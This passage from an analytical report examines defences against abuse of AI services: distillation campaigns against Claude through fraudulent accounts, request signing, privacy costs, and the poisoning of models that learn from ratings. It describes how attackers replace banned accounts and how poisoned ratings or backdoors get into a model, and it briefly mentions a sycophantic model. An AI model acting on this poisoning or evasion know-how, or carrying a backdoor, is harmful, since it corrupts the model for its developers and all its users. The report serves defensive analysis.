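Microsoft says its actions against cybercrime are often continuous and force criminals to rebuild at greater risk and expense. In an earlier case, six months after a court authorised the first seizures, Microsoft had to seize another domain from a group in Vietnam that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services*.

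### How banned accounts came back at Anthropic

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use the method to copy a model's abilities without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

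The companies used proxy services, which resell access and spread the requests over many accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic didn't say how long replacement took, but the campaigns could change quickly. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

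Replacement accounts come from an established trade. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes account farms, suppliers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. Some resellers also exploit free credits or student discounts, or open accounts with stolen credit cards.

Anthropic said in February that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. ICT Business' *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude* reports Anthropic's allegation that operators affiliated with Alibaba then used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1.8 times as many exchanges as in the three earlier campaigns combined. The bans and stricter checks hadn't closed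 off access, although Anthropic might have lost more without them.

Another accusation came in September, when Anthropic alleged that Chinese companies had sent their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

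In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. This is the largest reduction in any of these cases, though Anthropic called the evidence early. The figure measures data rather than accounts, so it isn't evidence that bans had begun to work. In February, Anthropic was already developing changes to the product and the model to make Claude's answers less useful for training a competitor.

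### Asking payment firms to cut off deepfake sellers

Sellers of software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent operate much like pharmacies advertised through spam, selling to the public and taking ordinary payments. In August 2025 the State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, noting that some sellers' websites displayed these companies' logos.

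In the letter, the attorneys general asked each company to describe how it found such sellers and stopped their payments, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to search for sellers actively, not just respond to reports. They cited as precedents Mastercard's decision to stop payments to the pornography site Pornhub in 2020 and a card processor's decision to drop Civitai, a site people had used to generate pornography with AI.

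Payments Dive reported that five of the six companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In May 2026 the campaign group UltraViolet (2026) asked for action against app stores, citing the attorneys general's 2025 letters, which it said 47 of them had supported. The group evidently didn't think pressure on payment firms had solved the problem, but its letter doesn't show how many sellers lost their accounts.

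The attorneys general set no deadline and threatened no penalty, so they may have less effect than trademark owners' complaints had on counterfeit software. Those complaints named particular shops and exposed the shops' banks to fines. Regular test purchases, like those McCoy and colleagues made from spam-advertised shops, would show whether sellers had lost their accounts or just moved to another bank.

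Cutting off payments would work against the corruption of learning models only where someone sells that corruption as a service. The companies that tried to plant mentions of themselves in assistants' memories wanted publicity, and they could have paid an agency to do it. A payment firm could cut off such an agency if the firm's terms prohibited the practice. Someone who plants a false statement for their own reasons has no customers, and so no merchant account to lose.

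### How a website checks a signed request

Some visitors to websites are now software agents, programs that browse or shop on a person's behalf. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets operators sign their agents' requests. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature for shopping. Like DKIM for email, both use a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature.

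Suppose a company at agent.example runs a shopping agent, and the agent requests a page from shop.example:

1. The company publishes its public key in a directory on its own website. In Visa's version, the shop can get the key from Visa.
2. The agent's software puts together a short text that includes the shop's domain, the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs the text and sends the signature with the request.
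3. The shop looks up the public key and reconstructs the text from the request it has received.
4. It checks that the signature matches both the text and the key.
5. It rejects the request if the signature has expired. If the request contains a one-time number, the shop also checks that it hasn't seen that number before, which prevents anyone from copying the request and sending it again.

A common signature method, Ed25519, uses points on a curve. Computers can add these points together and multiply them by whole numbers. Everyone knows the starting point, B. The private key is a secret number a, and the public key is the point A = aB. To sign a text, the software chooses another secret number r and calculates the point R = rB. It also calculates a number h from R, A and the text, and then:

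**s = r + h × a**

The signature consists of R and s. The shop calculates h for itself and accepts the signature if:

**sB = R + hA**

With the small values a = 7, r = 5 and h = 3, s is 26. The left side is 26B, and the right side is 5B + 3 × 7B, which is also 26B. If someone alters the text and h becomes 4, the right side becomes 33B and the check fails. Real signatures use numbers with more than 70 digits and keep only the remainder after dividing s by a fixed large number. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate a from A at that size with an ordinary computer.

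Like a DMARC pass on an email, a valid signature doesn't show that the sender is honest, and it doesn't show whether the key has been stolen. But it lets a website block one operator without blocking all agents.

A developer could also use signatures to protect a learning model. If one company ran 1,000 agents and each submitted a rating, the developer could recognise their common operator and apply a single limit to all of them. This would work only if the company couldn't easily obtain 1,000 identities.

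Certificates for signing software are a discouraging precedent, because a signature can be mathematically valid even when the identity behind it is false. internetcases summarises a May 2026 ruling in Microsoft's case against people who used shell companies and forged government documents to pass identity checks and obtain certificates, which they advertised on Telegram. They continued after Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025.

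### The cost to privacy and access

To detect abuse across many requests, a company has to keep records of what people write. According to Microsoft's complaint against Storm-2139, the company stored all prompts and answers in its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could read those that its monitoring flagged. Approved customers with sensitive data could turn the monitoring off, and Microsoft then stored none of their prompts or answers. That protected their privacy, but it would have made it harder to notice a thief using one of their keys.

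The records can reveal a lot about individuals. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched information in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. A company could use the same techniques to identify a dissident or a journalist's source. A company whose model keeps learning from users' ratings needs to keep enough information to remove an attacker's ratings later, which conflicts directly with separating ratings from users' identities, as Anthropic does.

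Identity checks also exclude honest people. Someone without an accepted document may be unable to open an account, while a criminal can pay a broker for a false identity. When proxy services mix their customers' traffic, a ban can cut off people who had nothing to do with distillation. Some of them may have used a proxy because Anthropic offers no commercial access in their country. If shops began to accept only agents that Visa recognised, small developers could have trouble getting their agents accepted, and Visa would gain more of the regulatory power that critics of payment firms already object to.

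### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for controls outside the model. They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An email tells an employee that a project deadline is urgent and asks them to click a link. The text could be identical to a real reminder, because the harmful part is the page behind the link. Someone who asks a language model to write the email doesn't have to show it that page, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing ordinary ones too. A mail provider can examine the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor considered email scanners and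 lists of malicious web addresses the best defences, whoever wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting defences where the necessary information is. The history of spam supports this argument, but it doesn't support every measure outside a language model equally. An email scanner may itself be a learning model, and spammers have sent false reports to Gmail's scanner. The argument supports using a well-informed mail filter at least as much as a takedown.

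They also thought it was much easier to identify abusive accounts afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests together. At the time, developers had published too little for anyone to judge how well such detection worked. The distillation cases now give this view some support. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much more suspicious. However, the replacement accounts are evidence that recognising abusers is easier than preventing them from returning.

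Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to produce. They originally included sexual images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has consented. They still thought it reasonable for a model to refuse all nude images, because honest users would lose much less than if it refused to write any emails.

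The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that aligning models was not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In practice, the choice depends on how much harmless use a refusal would prevent and whether anyone else is better placed to recognise the harm.

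Their essay is mainly about misuse, and part of its argument does not hold when an attacker corrupts the model itself. A backdoor stays in the weights wherever people use the model, so in this case the lack of safety is a property of the model. But the evidence that could have prevented the backdoor, such as which accounts submitted the poisoned ratings, is still outside the model.

### How attacks on a model's learning differ from spam

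Account networks as large as those Anthropic found would be a serious threat to a model that learns from ratings. Even with a limit of one rating per account, 20,000 accounts could submit 20,000 ratings. That is 100 times the number used in the main laboratory experiments on planting false answers, though only 0.2 percent of an update that uses 10 million ratings. The developer would therefore also have to recognise that the accounts were working together.

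The same comparison makes the reduction in distillation less reassuring. If 99 percent of the Alibaba campaign's exchanges had failed, about 288,000 would still have succeeded. That may be too few to copy a model well, but it is far more than the few hundred poisoned examples that changed small models in lab experiments.

A developer has more time than a mail provider, which must decide about a message within seconds. The developer could hold ratings for a month before training on them and discard those from any account it had banned in the meantime. This would be impossible with Cursor's five-hour training cycle, so updating very frequently loses some of the benefit of account monitoring.

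**Open models.** A model whose weights anyone can download has no accounts to close, and its developer can't see how people use it. This is a strong objection to relying on bans to prevent misuse, but a weaker one to defences such as email scanners, which work the same way whichever model wrote the message. Users who train a downloaded copy change only that copy, so their feedback can't corrupt everyone else's. But poisoned web text can get into an open model before its release, and the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o only because the model ran on servers it controlled.

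Closing merchant accounts can't bankrupt attackers who don't need income from their attacks, such as government agencies and political activists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, as well as by criminals seeking money. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each type of attacker is.

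Such attackers still have to pay for accounts, so a higher price limits what they can do. A budget of $10,000 would buy about 38,000 accounts at the American price for phone verification, but only about 2,000 at the Japanese price. At the Japanese price, that budget would be too small for an attack that needs 10,000 ratings, but enough for one that needs 200. Raising the price of accounts therefore helps much more when the training method can already tolerate some false ratings.

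**One success can be enough.** A mail filter can let through one message in 1,000 and still be very useful, because most leaked messages do little harm. A single successful attack on a shared model could affect all its users. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts to corrupt a model, and outside controls stop each one with the same probability:

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
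|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

For spam, the middle column matters most, so improving the filter from 90 to 99 percent cuts the harm by nine tenths. If one success does nearly all the damage, the last column matters more, and the same improvement still leaves the attacker with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. Real attempts aren't independent, because a developer who detects one can look for others like it, and the attacker may lose some accounts with each failure. Some successes also do limited damage, such as a false memory or a visible fault that the developer can reverse. The worst case is a hidden backdoor in shared weights. Outside controls can reduce the number of attempts to plant one, but the model's training still has to withstand those that get through.
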